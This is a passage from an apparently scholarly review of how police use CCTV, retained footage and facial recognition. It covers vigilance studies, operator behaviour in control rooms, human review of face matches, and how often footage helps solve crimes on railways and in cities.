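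The base-rate argument is therefore strong against searches for rare behaviour that nobody can define well, but much weaker against searches for a known face or number plate, where the software has a definite target and a person can quickly check the match. During six hours in Ilford, east London, in January 2026, Metropolitan Police officers had only 12 alerts to deal with, none of them false, according to the force's log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026*.

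With software this accurate, a low base rate wastes time by giving staff almost nothing to respond to, rather than too many alerts. By June 2026, the London rail police's trial had scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

### What the arithmetic predicts

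If these formulas describe police work reasonably well, several things should be measurable:

- Footage should help solve more crimes when the victim knows the time and place. If a shortage of viewers is the problem, extra staff or good search software should narrow the gap between these cases and the rest. If it doesn't, the footage probably never showed the offender clearly.
- Software that looks for vaguely defined suspicious behaviour should produce mostly false alerts, while searches for known faces and plates should produce few. Staff who get mostly false alerts should start to ignore them, if Axelsson is right.
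- Arrests from accurate live facial recognition should depend mainly on how many wanted people walk past and whether officers are there to stop them. Scanning more faces in places that wanted people avoid should add very little.
- New alerts should slow the response to other calls most when patrols are already busy. If a force adds many alerts on Friday nights and other calls are answered just as quickly, it had more spare capacity than the claim about staff shortages implies.

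## Experiments and control-room studies of people who watch screens and check matches

The formulas for review work assume that anyone who looks at a picture or an alert judges it correctly. Psychologists have tested that assumption since the 1940s, first with people watching for rare signals and later with people checking faces that software had picked out. Other researchers have sat in control rooms and recorded what camera operators do.

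### Does attention collapse after 20 minutes?

During the Second World War, British airmen patrolling the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his 1948 clock test, people watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and reported its occasional double steps. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies review, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session.

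Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and many later experiments have found it. The security industry often makes a stronger claim, that attention collapses after about 20 minutes. *Understanding The Challenges of CCTV Monitoring*, an advice page from the security firm SecuriGroup, recommends shifts of around that length. Mary Green of Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre, made an early version of the claim in a 1999 guide to school security. Green wrote that after 20 minutes of watching monitors, most people's attention had fallen well below acceptable levels. The guide attributes this to experiments at Sandia some 20 years earlier but gives no detection rates, so readers can't tell what "acceptable" meant.

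A 1974 review by Teichner found that the decline in people's ability to detect signals usually levels off within 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of it happens in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the research by psychologists at Dalhousie University, reprints results from three laboratories. People detected roughly 67% to 85% of signals at the start, and between just over 50% and 75% by the end of sessions that lasted up to two hours. That is a serious loss, but having an operator who is an hour into a shift is still far better than having no one watch.

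Short shifts may be sensible anyway. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

### Seeing less or reporting less

Operators may report fewer incidents because they have become worse at telling trouble from harmless activity, or because they now want more evidence before they speak up. Signal detection theory separates the two. It measures the ability to tell them apart, called sensitivity, as:

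d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose an operator at the start of a shift reports 85% of real incidents and 5% of harmless scenes, which gives a d′ of about 2.7. An hour later, the operator reports 70% of real incidents and 1.5% of harmless scenes, so d′ is still about 2.7. The operator can tell the two apart as well as before but has become more cautious about reporting, much like software with a raised alert threshold. If the operator had still reported 5% of harmless scenes, d′ would have dropped to about 2.2, which would mean that the operator had become worse at telling the two apart.

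Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether people become less able to detect signals during a long watch or more cautious about reporting them. Broadbent and Gregory found that year that people became more cautious, while Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. *The vigilance decrement* describes recent challenges to the evidence for falling sensitivity, partly because many experiments produced few false alarms, which makes d′, the measure of sensitivity, hard to estimate. People may also look away or daydream, and then they report nothing. The explanation matters to a control room manager because better screens won't help an operator who sees an incident and decides not to report it.

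Laboratory results may also overstate or understate how well operators watch street cameras. The three laboratories' experiments had about 30 signals an hour, whereas an operator may wait a whole shift for one robbery, and people miss a larger share of signals when they are rare. But a fight outside a pub lasts much longer than the double step of a pointer, and people are less likely to miss signals that stay visible for longer.

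### How many pictures one person can watch

The experiment people usually cite is Tickner and Poulton's *Monitoring up to 16 synthetic television pictures showing a great deal of movement* (1973), in which observers looked for incidents on banks of screens. *The Human Ceiling*, a paper from a company that sells video-analysis software, says that detection rates in what it calls the classic experiment were roughly 84% on nine monitors and 64% on sixteen. These figures probably come from Tickner and Poulton, but the company is not an ideal source for them because it sells an alternative to human watchers.

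Even if the figures are right, they don't show that sixteen screens are worse than nine. If each screen shows ten incidents, an operator with nine screens detects about 76 of 90, and one with sixteen detects about 102 of 160. The second operator misses a larger share but still catches more. Adding screens reduces the number of incidents caught only if the detection rate falls by a larger factor than the number of incidents on view rises.

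Official guidance is also based on little evidence. Schreibers, Landman and Pikaar (2012), in *Human Factors of CCTV*, found about 40 recent publications on how people work with camera pictures and called the available design guidance disappointing. The most specific limits they found were nine pictures for general surveillance of busy scenes and sixteen for scenes with little movement. In one traffic-control trial, ten operators detected objects on the hard shoulder more reliably but somewhat more slowly when they checked one picture at a time than when they checked four together.

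More screens don't always make people's performance decline faster. In a 1963 experiment with three displays, performance declined from the first signal. But *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports little or no decline over several hours in a series of experiments from the same decade with 6 to 36 signal sources, though people missed many signals throughout. Nobody seems to have resolved this conflict.

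Real systems have far more cameras than the experiments had screens. Stockton Council's *Community Safety CCTV* reports that the English council's movable street cameras rose from 320 in 2020–21 to 521 in 2023–24, while the average number of officers per shift stayed at four. The number of cameras per officer therefore rose from 80 to 130. According to research by Gill and colleagues, cited by Schreibers and colleagues, above 100 cameras per operator the chance of detecting an incident drops substantially and operators start to wait for reports instead of looking for trouble.

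These ratios can make the problem look worse than it is, because nobody needs to watch a camera live if its main purpose is to record footage for later use. Norris and Armstrong's calculation in *CCTV and the Social Structuring of Surveillance* that a system with 20 cameras produces 43 million pictures a day can also exaggerate the problem, because it counts every frame of video. The same output is 480 hours of footage, which is still too much for one operator to watch.

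### What operators did in three British control rooms

Norris and Armstrong's work is the most detailed account of what operators watch. Between May 1995 and April 1996, observers spent 592 hours in three control rooms, shadowing 25 operators. They recorded 888 "targeted surveillances", in which an operator watched someone for more than a minute or somebody outside the control room, such as a police officer, asked for a camera. Norris (1997), in *Surveillance, Order and Social Control*, reports that operators' work led to 45 police deployments, 12 of which ended in an arrest. That is one deployment for every 13 hours of observation and one deployment ending in an arrest for every 49 hours.

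| Site | Cameras | Police deployments | Deployments with an arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metro City, a big-city centre | 32 | 32 | 9 |
| County Town, an affluent market town | over 100, about 25 of them usually on the main monitors | 10 | 3 |
| Inner City, a busy high street in a poor borough | 16 | 3 | 0 |

Inner City had the fewest cameras but did not do best, as it should have if the number of cameras were the main limit. Norris attributes the differences between sites mainly to how closely each control room worked with the police. Metro City's control room was inside a police station. In Inner City, operators hesitated to call the police even when they saw clear evidence of an offence, and the police often failed to respond when called. The sites also differed in crime and nightlife, so three cases can't prove Norris's explanation, but they fit poorly with the idea that the main shortage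 is of people to watch screens.

Operators also used much of their attention badly. They watched 36% of their targets for "no obvious reason", and only 24% because their behaviour seemed suspicious. In one case, an operator saw four boys aged between 10 and 12 enter a toy shop and decided that they were planning to steal. Two operators with two cameras waited six minutes for the boys to come out, then followed them through town looking for bulges under their T-shirts, but the boys had apparently taken nothing.

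Black people were targeted at between one and a half and two and a half times their share of the population. According to Statewatch's review of Norris and Armstrong's book, they made up 32% of targeted surveillances but only 14% of deployments. Over half of all deployments began with suspicious behaviour. Watching people because of their age, race or clothes was unfair to them and took time away from watching for the behaviour that led to a police response.

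Norris judged that the tapes probably held enough evidence for an arrest in 21 cases. But police settled some incidents informally, so the arrest count understates what the operators achieved. The study did not measure deterrence.

The study is now 30 years old, and its operators worked 42 to 60 hours a week for between £2.60 and £4.60 an hour. But *Not the Usual Suspects* (Keval and Sasse, 2010) reported many of the same problems, based on observations and interviews with 38 operators and 13 managers in 13 control rooms. There were too many cameras and too few operators, recordings were poor, equipment was badly set up, and systems did not work together. Earlier researchers had identified the same failures, and Keval and Sasse saw no improvement in control room design over the previous decade. More operators would solve only some of these problems, because they still couldn't identify faces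 in blurred recordings.

### Local knowledge and tips

Camera operators often have a good idea of when and where to look, unlike people in a vigilance experiment, who don't know when or where a signal will appear. Operators know which street gets rowdy when the clubs close, and a store detective may radio to say that a shoplifter has just run out. A tip like this reduces the task from watching every screen to finding one person near one shop, so an operator with 100 cameras may cope well. In about a third of the cases Norris recorded, the suspicion came from outside the control room.

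Operators rarely targeted people because they recognised them personally, though prior knowledge was important in the tips they received, especially those from store detectives. In *Proactive monitoring and operator discretion*, Piza and Moton (2023) analysed how long operators in Newark, New Jersey, watched people and whether they reported them. Factors affecting these decisions included whether the operator knew the person as a previous suspect, whether the view was obstructed, and the operator's rank. Local knowledge can direct operators' attention, but it can also lead them to keep watching the same people whether or not they are doing anything wrong.

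Experience may improve judgement as well. SEN News' *Study*, a trade press report on eye-movement research at three British universities, describes trained operators who anticipated trouble very quickly but waited about two seconds before making a judgement. This delay would matter little if police were ten minutes away, and the researchers thought it made operators more accurate and limited false alarms.

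### Newark's falling reports

The Newark police began installing cameras in 2007 and eventually had 146, but they did not add operators as the system grew. Two operators worked each shift, which left 73 cameras for each of them. Operators entered any incident they saw into the police dispatch system, where it joined the same queue as calls from the public.

Piza, Caplan and colleagues (2014), in *The effects of merging proactive CCTV monitoring with directed police patrol*, summarise what happened to the operators' output:

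| Weekly average | First 19 weeks | After expansion to 146 cameras | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that operators detected and reported | 26.84 | 2.11 | −92% |
| Enforcement actions that followed | 9.47 | 1.22 | −87% |

Each new phase of cameras was associated with a 36% to 47% drop in weekly detections. In their first year, nearly 18% of the cameras produced no detections, and almost three quarters produced five or fewer.

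Piza and colleagues think the growing number of cameras largely caused the fall. It probably contributed, but overload alone doesn't easily explain such a large fall. If two operators had only reached the limit of what they could watch, their total should have levelled off, because they could have kept watching the original cameras and ignored the rest. They may have spread their attention over new cameras in quieter places, or lost interest as the system became routine. Offenders may also have learned where the cameras were.

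In interviews, the operators themselves blamed the police response, saying they routinely left incidents unreported because of the long dispatch queue. One said that "by the time the radio car gets there they'll be long gone". The figures offer some support for this. Enforcement actions rose from 35% of detections in the early weeks to 58% after the expansion, as would be expected if operators had stopped reporting doubtful or fleeting incidents. They may have been seeing many more incidents than they reported.

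Piza and colleagues cite similar behaviour elsewhere. Operators in Oslo stopped reporting street drug deals because the police were more interested in traffickers, and another operator did not report shoplifting in progress because he thought too few staff were on duty to respond quickly. A shortage of officers can therefore be mistaken for a shortage of operators, and hiring more operators without freeing any patrols may produce few extra reports. In a later field trial in Newark, an extra operator worked with two dedicated patrol cars, and reports from the cameras involved rose sharply.

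### Checking a match that software suggests

With facial recognition, reviewers judge what the software has found instead of searching themselves. They do not need to stay vigilant for hours, but to check an alert they have to decide whether two pictures show the same stranger, which is surprisingly hard.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on a system that screens passport applications for identity fraud. For each photo, the software searched a large database and listed the most similar faces, and participants decided whether any showed the same person. They were wrong more than half the time with photos of adults and more than 60% of the time with photos of children. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students, so practice alone had not helped. Specially trained facial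 examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate than both groups.

The task was hard partly because the software had already removed the faces that anyone could rule out. As software improves, the wrong candidates that remain may look more like the person police want. An error rate for picking a face from a list doesn't apply to live facial recognition, where the operator usually compares one passer-by with one watchlist image and can ignore an unclear match.

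The answer reviewers are checking may also influence their judgement. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some saw a label saying that a computer or another person had already judged the pair to be the same person or different people. The labels moved their ratings by a full step on the response scale. These volunteers could still tell matching and non-matching pairs apart as well as people who saw no labels, which suggests they were still looking at the faces, but a "same person" label made them accept a match on weaker evidence.

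The label had the same effect whether it came from a computer or a person, even though the volunteers trusted people's judgement less. This is a problem for procedures that count two human reviews as two safeguards. If the investigating officer in a British after-the-event search knows which match the operator picked, the officer's review partly repeats the operator's. Police could reduce this effect by giving the second reviewer several faces without saying which one the operator chose. Wrongful arrests after face searches show that the usual checks can fail.

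Human review can also make decisions less accurate than the software's own. In *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2023) showed people the decisions of a simulated system that was right more than 90% of the time. Over five experiments, people did better with the system's help, but never as well as the system alone. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often failed to correct its mistakes, including some on pairs of faces that most people found easy.

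Police may still prefer to have a person check. Suppose software raises 100 alerts, of which 86 are correct, and the reviewer rejects half of the false ones but also a tenth of the correct ones. Officers would then stop seven innocent people instead of 14, but they would miss about nine wanted people. That may be worthwhile, but it means that having a person check every alert does not guarantee accuracy.

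### Trained examiners and people with exceptional face memory

Police could respond to these results by using better reviewers. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips and colleagues, 2018) compared several groups on 20 difficult pairs of faces. The groups included super-recognisers, who have an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. The score is the chance that someone rates a randomly chosen matching pair as more alike than a randomly chosen non-matching pair, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

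| Group | Median score |
|---|---|
| Trained facial examiners | 0.93 |
| Super-recognisers | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| Students | 0.68 |
| Best software tested | 0.96 |

Phillips and colleagues found that combining one examiner's ratings with those of the best software gave better results than combining two examiners' ratings. This seems to conflict with Carragher and Hancock's findings, but the methods were different. Phillips and colleagues averaged ratings that people and software had made separately, so neither could influence the other. Carragher and Hancock showed people the software's answer first and let them overrule it. A police force that wants the benefit of both should probably record the reviewer's opinion before revealing the software's score.

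The examiners and super-recognisers had up to three months for the test and could use their usual tools. Those conditions are realistic for a murder investigation with one important picture, but not for live facial recognition, where the operator has to decide before the person walks out of sight. Most forces also could not staff every camera van with a trained examiner.

Unlike participants in tests with photographs, an officer on the street can ask the person's name, look at identity documents or check for a tattoo. These checks can correct a mistake within minutes, but only after police have stopped someone who may have done nothing wrong.

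## Case files: when retained footage helps to solve a crime

Searching retained footage is easier than watching live screens, because detectives already know that a crime has happened and often roughly when. The most detailed evidence on how often the footage helps comes from railways, which have far more cameras than most streets.

### A quarter of a million railway crimes

Since 2010, British Transport Police, the force that covers Britain's railways, have asked the supervisor of every investigation whether camera footage was useful and, if not, why. Ashby (2017), in *The Value of CCTV Surveillance Cameras as an Investigative Tool*, analysed 251,195 crimes that the force recorded between 2011 and 2015. Footage was available in 45% of cases and useful in 29%, or about two thirds of the cases where it was available.

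Police solved 55.7% of robberies with useful footage but only 8.9% of those without. A crime counted as solved if a prosecutor, or in minor cases a specially trained officer, decided that there was enough evidence to send a suspect to court. The difference varied widely between offences:

| Offence | Difference in share solved when footage was useful (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Robbery | +47 |
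| Bicycle theft | +30 |
| Criminal damage | +30 |
| Serious assault | +27 |
| Theft from the person | +25 |
| Sexual offences | +18 |
| Shoplifting | +10 |
| Public order offences | −3 |
| Drugs, weapons, fraud | no significant difference |
| All crimes | +25 |

Police usually discover drugs and weapons by searching someone, so they already have a suspect and don't need footage to find one. Fraud often depends on the offender's intent, which footage rarely shows. Ashby suggests that some shopkeepers report shoplifting only when they have caught the thief.

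### Why footage didn't help in the other cases

Supervisors' reasons help to distinguish staff shortages from other problems. The last column below is a judgement about each reason and does not come from Ashby's data.

| Reason | Share of all crimes | Could more staff time help? |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras did not cover the place | 29.2% | No |
| Officers did not request the recording | 20.1% | Sometimes |
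| Officers viewed the recording but it did not show the incident | 10.5% | Rarely |
| Images were too poor | 4.9% | No |
| The system recorded over the footage before police retrieved it | 2.9% | Often |
| The camera system was faulty | 2.4% | No |
| Someone requested or retrieved the wrong images | 0.5% | Perhaps |

In more than a third of all crimes, the obstacle was poor camera coverage, poor picture quality or broken equipment, which extra viewers could not have fixed. Staff time might have mattered in up to about a quarter of crimes, and in nearly all of those, officers never asked for the recording.

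Some of those officers did not need footage, such as when a suspect confesses on the spot. Ashby found that the odds of footage being available were about half as high in crimes that police solved within three days. But officers also seem to have skipped footage because the crime was minor. They were more likely to have it for serious crimes, yet footage of minor crimes was just as likely to be useful when they had it. Ashby concludes that officers could get more out of footage in minor cases. That is plausible, though they may already be requesting it in the minor cases that look most promising.

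Gaps in camera coverage are the largest single reason for missing footage even on the railway, where the industry's specification for new systems calls for cameras to cover at least 90% of areas such as platforms and ticket halls. Gaps are probably a bigger problem elsewhere. A 2008 evaluation, cited in *Does CCTV help police solve crime?* (Morgan and Dowling, 2019), found that San Francisco detectives requested footage from the city's street cameras 120 times over three years, and that these requests led to charges in six cases. Low figures like this do not show that footage is useless when it exists. Ashby compares that inference to calling witness evidence unhelpful because some crimes have no witnesses.

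### Long time windows and stolen bicycles

Police often know only the earliest and latest times a crime could have happened, such as when a commuter parked her car and when she returned to find its window broken. In Ashby's data, the gap between these times was under ten minutes for 54% of crimes and more than an hour for about 27%.

A longer window made footage less available and less useful. Ashby's estimates imply that, for the same kind of offence in the same kind of place, widening the window from ten minutes to a day cuts the odds of having footage by about 35%. When police do have footage, the odds that it is useful fall by 39%. Officers may decide that a day of video is too much to request, or they may watch it and miss the few seconds that matter. Both falls are substantial, but a day contains 144 times as much video as ten minutes, and one would expect police to give up far more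 often if they had to watch all of it at a steady pace.

The same force later set an explicit limit on viewing. From August 2024, its policy was not to investigate thefts at stations of bicycles left for more than two hours or worth less than £200. After an outcry in October 2025, a senior officer said police couldn't "watch tens of hours of footage for a single bike theft", according to BikeRadar's *British Transport Police clarifies its policy around investigation of bike thefts*. The force said it would review about two hours of video per theft. According to the cycling news site road.cc, it argued that longer viewing would take officers away from emergencies, patrols and violent or sexual crimes.

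McMonagle (2025), in *Open letter*, replied for the charity Cycling UK that officers didn't need to watch all the footage, because they could keep halving the recording to find when the bicycle disappeared. The force dropped the two-hour rule on 5 January 2026 and promised investigators more training in examining footage, according to The Independent's *Police taking more action over bike thefts after ‘decriminalisation’ complaints*. It now investigates a theft if the bicycle is identifiable on camera or someone saw it being stolen.

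The limit on review capacity therefore came partly from how police searched the footage, and inefficient searching can make a force look short of staff. But once police find the moment of the theft, identifying a hooded thief may take much longer. Only 0.5% of more than 4,000 reported bicycle thefts at stations had led to a charge, according to figures that campaigners obtained just before the change.

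### Why the raw differences are probably too large

Ashby's 47-point difference for robbery does not mean that useful footage raises the chance of solving a robbery by 47 points, because supervisors judged the footage at the end of the investigation, when they knew how it had turned out. Suppose detectives view footage in 100 robberies and it makes no difference to any of them. They solve 40 because witnesses name the robber. Supervisors then call the footage useful in 35 of the 40 solved cases, since it shows the man police have charged, but in only 15 of the 60 unsolved ones. Police will appear to have solved 70% of robberies with useful footage and 10% of those without.

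Ashby knew of no obvious bias in the supervisors' answers, but one result could be a sign of bias. Ashby had expected footage to be less useful in crimes that police solved within three days. When footage was available in those cases, the odds of a supervisor calling it useful were about four times as high as in other cases. Perhaps police solved those crimes quickly because of the footage, or perhaps supervisors gave it credit because the case had gone well.

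Selection can have a similar effect even if supervisors judge perfectly. A detective who works hard on a case may collect footage, interview more witnesses and follow up fingerprints, and any of these might solve it. Cameras also tend to be in well-lit, staffed places where other evidence is easier to find.

Morgan and Dowling tried to remove some of these differences with data from the New South Wales railways, which have about 11,000 cameras. They used 22,370 criminal matters from 2014 to 2017, leaving out those that police detected themselves or solved on the day. Police had requested footage in 27% of the matters. Where they could, the researchers paired each matter that had a request with one that had none, matching them on type of offence and choosing pairs that were similar in severity, time, place and length of time window.

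Police solved 24.8% of the cases where they had requested footage and an estimated 21.0% of comparable cases where they had not. The difference is 3.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2 points. If only requests that produced footage are counted, the figures are 27.2% and 22.8%.

The Australian figure of four or five points is far below Ashby's 25 points for all crimes. This is partly because Ashby compares cases with useful footage against all others, whereas the Australian figure is an average over all the footage police received, including video that showed nothing. But that explains only part of the gap. If two thirds of the footage is useful, and useful footage adds 25 points, requests that produce footage should add about 17 points on average. The two railways, their crimes and their definitions of "solved" differ, but biases in the raw comparison probably account for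 a good part of the rest.

Matching does not solve the problem completely, because Morgan and Dowling had no data on witness statements or on how hard detectives worked. They point out that police made half of their requests within a day of the incident, which suggests that getting footage is an early step and not just a by-product of a long investigation. Police were less likely to solve cases in which they asked for footage and didn't get it than cases in which they never asked. Morgan and Dowling think that a failed request may discourage officers from going further. Another possibility is that officers ask for footage when they have little else to go on, in which case the 3.8 points would understate the value of footage.

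### What officers want the footage for

The Australian results also differ by offence:

| Offence | Solved, footage requested | Solved, no request |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 18.1% | 10.6% |
| Theft and burglary | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| Assault | 33.7% | 30.0% |

The difference for assault could easily be due to chance. But in *How do police use CCTV footage in criminal investigations?*, Dowling, Morgan and colleagues (2019) interviewed 146 officers who had recently requested footage from the same rail network and found the most positive results for assault.

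The two findings are compatible because officers use the footage for different purposes. Morgan and Dowling explain that in assault cases they mostly wanted to check people's statements or establish whether an offence had happened. The victim has seen the attacker and may know him, so police often don't need footage to identify him. Footage may still save an innocent man from a charge or expose a false report, but clearance rates don't measure either outcome. The exception was assaults between midnight and 6am, when there are fewer witnesses. Police solved 35.2% of those where they had requested footage and 6.7% of comparable ones where they hadn't. The gap is striking, but the finding comes from one subset of the data and needs repeating elsewhere.

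Nine in ten of the officers used the footage when it was available, and two thirds could use it for the reason they had requested it. Two thirds received pictures of a suspect, but only one third received pictures of the incident itself. For example, a camera at the station gate may record a man leaving with someone else's bag even if no camera recorded him taking it. One in three officers had trouble with picture quality or coverage. All of the officers had asked for footage, so we can learn little from their answers about cases in which officers didn't ask for it.

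The railway also has to limit searches for footage. Police made about 17 requests a day in 2014, according to *Police use of CCTV on the rail network* (Morgan and Coughlan, 2018). The same staff retrieve the video and monitor the cameras live. After 2012, the operator stopped accepting requests to look for people who might have caught a train before or after a crime somewhere else, except in major incidents. If the phone robber from the high street had escaped by train in Sydney, detectives might have been unable to get the station footage, even though it existed.

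### Shootings in Chicago

Results for street cameras are less encouraging. Piza, Connealy and colleagues (2025), in *The relative and joint effects of gunshot detection technology and video surveillance*, studied whether cameras and gunshot sensors helped Chicago police clear fatal and nonfatal shootings. They weighted the comparison cases so that, as a group, they closely resembled the shootings covered by the technology. They found no detectable effect of cameras, sensors or the two together on clearance.

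The study may have missed a benefit too small to distinguish from chance. But for gunshot sensors, the result fits earlier work. None of seven previous evaluations found that clearance rose after police began using them, according to Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago*. Another matched study led by Piza found no significant effect on evidence collection either, and police were 15% more likely to classify reported gunfire as unfounded in areas with sensors.

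Cameras seem to help solve railway thefts but not shootings, for several possible reasons. Police investigate shootings more thoroughly than thefts, so they may already collect video from shops and doorbells, and a public camera adds little. Footage may show a car or a hooded figure without revealing who fired. Or police may know who did it but have no witness willing to testify.

The evidence is mixed for other street crimes. Wheeler, in *CCTV and clearance rates paper published*, describes a study of crimes near 329 cameras that Dallas police installed and monitored between 2014 and 2017. Arietti (2023), in *Do real-time crime centers improve case clearance?*, lists the Dallas study among those that found modest gains in clearance, in this case mainly for theft, and cites others that found no significant gain.

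### Support centres with their own staff

The one positive result in the Chicago shootings study was that police were more likely to clear nonfatal shootings in districts with a Strategic Decision Support Center, the city's name for a local real-time crime centre. Staff there combine information from cameras, gunshot sensors, maps and police databases, and pass what they find to patrols and detectives. Piza and colleagues included the centres only to adjust their main comparison, so the result justifies further study but is not a proper test of the centres' effect.

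Chicago opened the centres in 20 of its police districts between 2017 and 2019. Because they opened at different times, Arietti could compare changes in clearance rates between districts that had a centre and districts that did not yet have one. In relative terms, clearance rates rose by 5% for violent crime and 12% for property crime. On average, police cleared about 40% of violent crimes and 16.5% of property crimes, so each gain is roughly two percentage points. For a typical district, that means about six more violent crimes and nine more property crimes cleared each month.

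Each centre has two officers, a supervisor and a civilian crime analyst. The rooms and equipment cost about $10.6 million, plus $600,000 a year, excluding wages. Arietti's study can't separate the effect of these staff from the effects of the new equipment and of the meetings where centre staff, detectives and prosecutors discussed cases. The number of cameras in a district showed no link with clearance, but it changed little during the study, so this is weak evidence that cameras don't matter.

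The gains are also less certain than they first appear. Almost half of the cleared violent crimes, excluding murders, were cleared by "exceptional means", without an arrest. When Arietti left out such cases, the gains for violent and property crime were no longer statistically significant, though the gain for all crime remained. But a centre may also help to solve crimes in neighbouring districts, which would make its effect look smaller than it is.

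A study in Miami found a larger effect. The odds of clearing a violent crime were 66% higher in 648 cases that received help from the city's centre than in comparison cases. If the clearance rate were otherwise 40%, that help would raise it to about 53%. But the centre helped with only a small share of violent crimes, and if staff picked cases that already had a good lead, the figure exaggerates their contribution. Chicago's district-wide comparison avoids that problem, which is a reason to trust its smaller estimate more. Arietti reports that at least 143 American centres existed by 2023. But in a survey of 44 agencies, fewer than half recorded what their centres achieved.

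### Murder detectives and their footage

A murder inquiry gets more detectives than almost any other case, so a shortage of people to watch footage should affect it least. *The Use of CCTV during Homicide Investigations* (Brookman, Jones and colleagues, 2020) draws on the case papers of 44 British homicides, interviews with 144 detectives, scientists and other specialists, and more than 700 hours of observing live investigations.

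Footage featured in 42 of the 44 cases. It helped police identify 15 of 61 offenders, 12 of them within the first four days, and contributed to the decision to charge 35 of 60. Both figures are higher than those for any other forensic method, including DNA and phone data. But detectives nearly always combined footage with other evidence. They identified 23 offenders on the first day from witnesses or confessions, without forensic technology. Brookman and colleagues describe footage as important to identifying the offender in only four cases, all of which involved strangers or people who barely knew each other. This fits the Australian pattern, in which footage matters most when nobody can name the offender.

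According to the plan for one investigation, each minute of footage took an estimated hour to view and log. Officers preparing evidence have to stop, rewind and write down what each person does. At that rate, twenty minutes of video from a single shop camera would take two and a half working days. Detectives would not log every minute they skim, but anything that might reach a court needs to be logged in this detail.

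Collecting the video also caused problems. In one case, detectives wanted five hours of footage from every bus that had passed a flat where someone had been attacked. That would have meant taking 30 to 40 buses out of service, so they settled for one hour. Elsewhere, because of poor record-keeping, detectives went to premises that colleagues had already visited.

Police lost evidence when they delayed collecting footage. *The camera never lies?* (Jones and Brookman, 2023) reports that systems often recorded over footage within seven to ten days. In one investigation, an elderly couple's camera faced a suspect's home, but the detective who called could not copy the recording. The detective was told that the system kept footage for two weeks, so the senior officer decided to wait until Monday for a technician, but by then the footage was gone.

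The New South Wales railway keeps footage for 14 days, and police there made three quarters of their requests within five days. Keeping footage for a week would therefore be enough for most requests. Later requests may be disproportionately important, though, such as those made when a witness comes forward late or when detectives learn of a suspect's route only after examining his phone. Longer storage would help in those cases, but it would also mean keeping more video of people who have done nothing wrong.

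More staff would not have prevented all the misreadings. In one case, police found a man dead in his cottage. Poor-quality footage of the outside seemed to show no activity that night, so they thought he had probably killed himself. After a forensic scientist raised concerns, experts enhanced the video and found faint changes in light at the front door, which turned out to be caused by the killer going in. In another case, witnesses to a murder outside a nightclub named the attacker as Samuel (a pseudonym). Detectives compared the club's footage with custody and social media photos, thought they had found him, and arrested the wrong Samuel. The lighting in the pictures was different, and knowing the name had probably made the detectives more likely to see a match.

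Detectives could also explain away evidence that did not fit their theory. When a suspect's coat seemed a different colour from the one on camera, a sergeant blamed the image quality and decided against calling an expert because "we know it's him". Another viewer who had heard the same theory might well have agreed with the sergeant.

### How many more crimes extra staff might solve

Ashby's figures allow a rough estimate of what more staff time could achieve on British railways. Requesting footage in every case where officers didn't would have meant about 10,000 more requests a year. If each request raised the chance of solving the crime by 3.8 percentage points, as in New South Wales, police would have solved about 380 more crimes a year. If two thirds of the footage had been useful, and useful footage had added Ashby's full 25 points, they would have solved about 1,600 more. That is one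 extra solved crime for every 6 to 26 requests, and it would raise the share of all railway crimes solved by 0.8 to 3.3 percentage points. Both estimates are probably too high, because officers had already solved some of these crimes and had good reason to expect nothing from the footage in others.

Police could get more from retained footage by choosing which cases to use it on. The best candidates are thefts, robberies and damage by strangers, in places with good cameras, where the crime left a visible change or the victim can say when it happened to within an hour or so. Someone has to collect the footage within about a week, and staff to do this may be scarcer than the footage. According to the College of Policing, one British force has three specialist CCTV investigators, one per division, who visit scenes and download and review recordings. A fourth would probably help with street robberies,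 but there is little sign that a lack of footage is what keeps Chicago detectives from solving shootings.

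## Large investigations: footage viewed by hand, face searches and bulk phone records

After a riot or a terrorist attack, a police force can put hundreds of people on one investigation. These cases show how much work it takes to review footage when staff are plentiful, and how police identify people from images. They can't show how often the same methods work or whether police would have found the suspects anyway, and the best-known cases are mostly successes.

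| | London riots, 2011 | Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | Salisbury poisoning, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footage | over 200,000 hours | hundreds of hours in the first days | over 11,000 hours |
| Staff | 633 at the peak | over 1,000 officers, dozens of them watching video | about 250 detectives |
| Time taken | more than a year | two days to find a suspect on video, under four to name him | six months to bring charges |
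| Source of the names | officers and the public recognised faces | a relative's phone call | travel records combined with footage |

### The London riots

Days after the riots of August 2011, the Metropolitan Police had about 500 officers on the investigation and 125 people going through footage, according to police figures in ChiswickW4's *7.5 Million People Now Viewed Police Suspect Page* (2011). The force estimated that it had 20,000 hours to view, but the total eventually reached 200,000.

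William Lyle, the detective in charge, described the work to O'Mahony and Berkoff for *Metropolitan Police makes huge advances in use of CCTV in investigations*. Viewers went through all 200,000 hours of footage and gave each offender they saw a reference number. Starting with the most serious offences, a colleague then searched the footage again for everything else that person had done, which could take several hundred hours. At normal speed, watching it all once would take 125 people 200 working days of eight hours each. The force also trained 60 members of the public as viewers.

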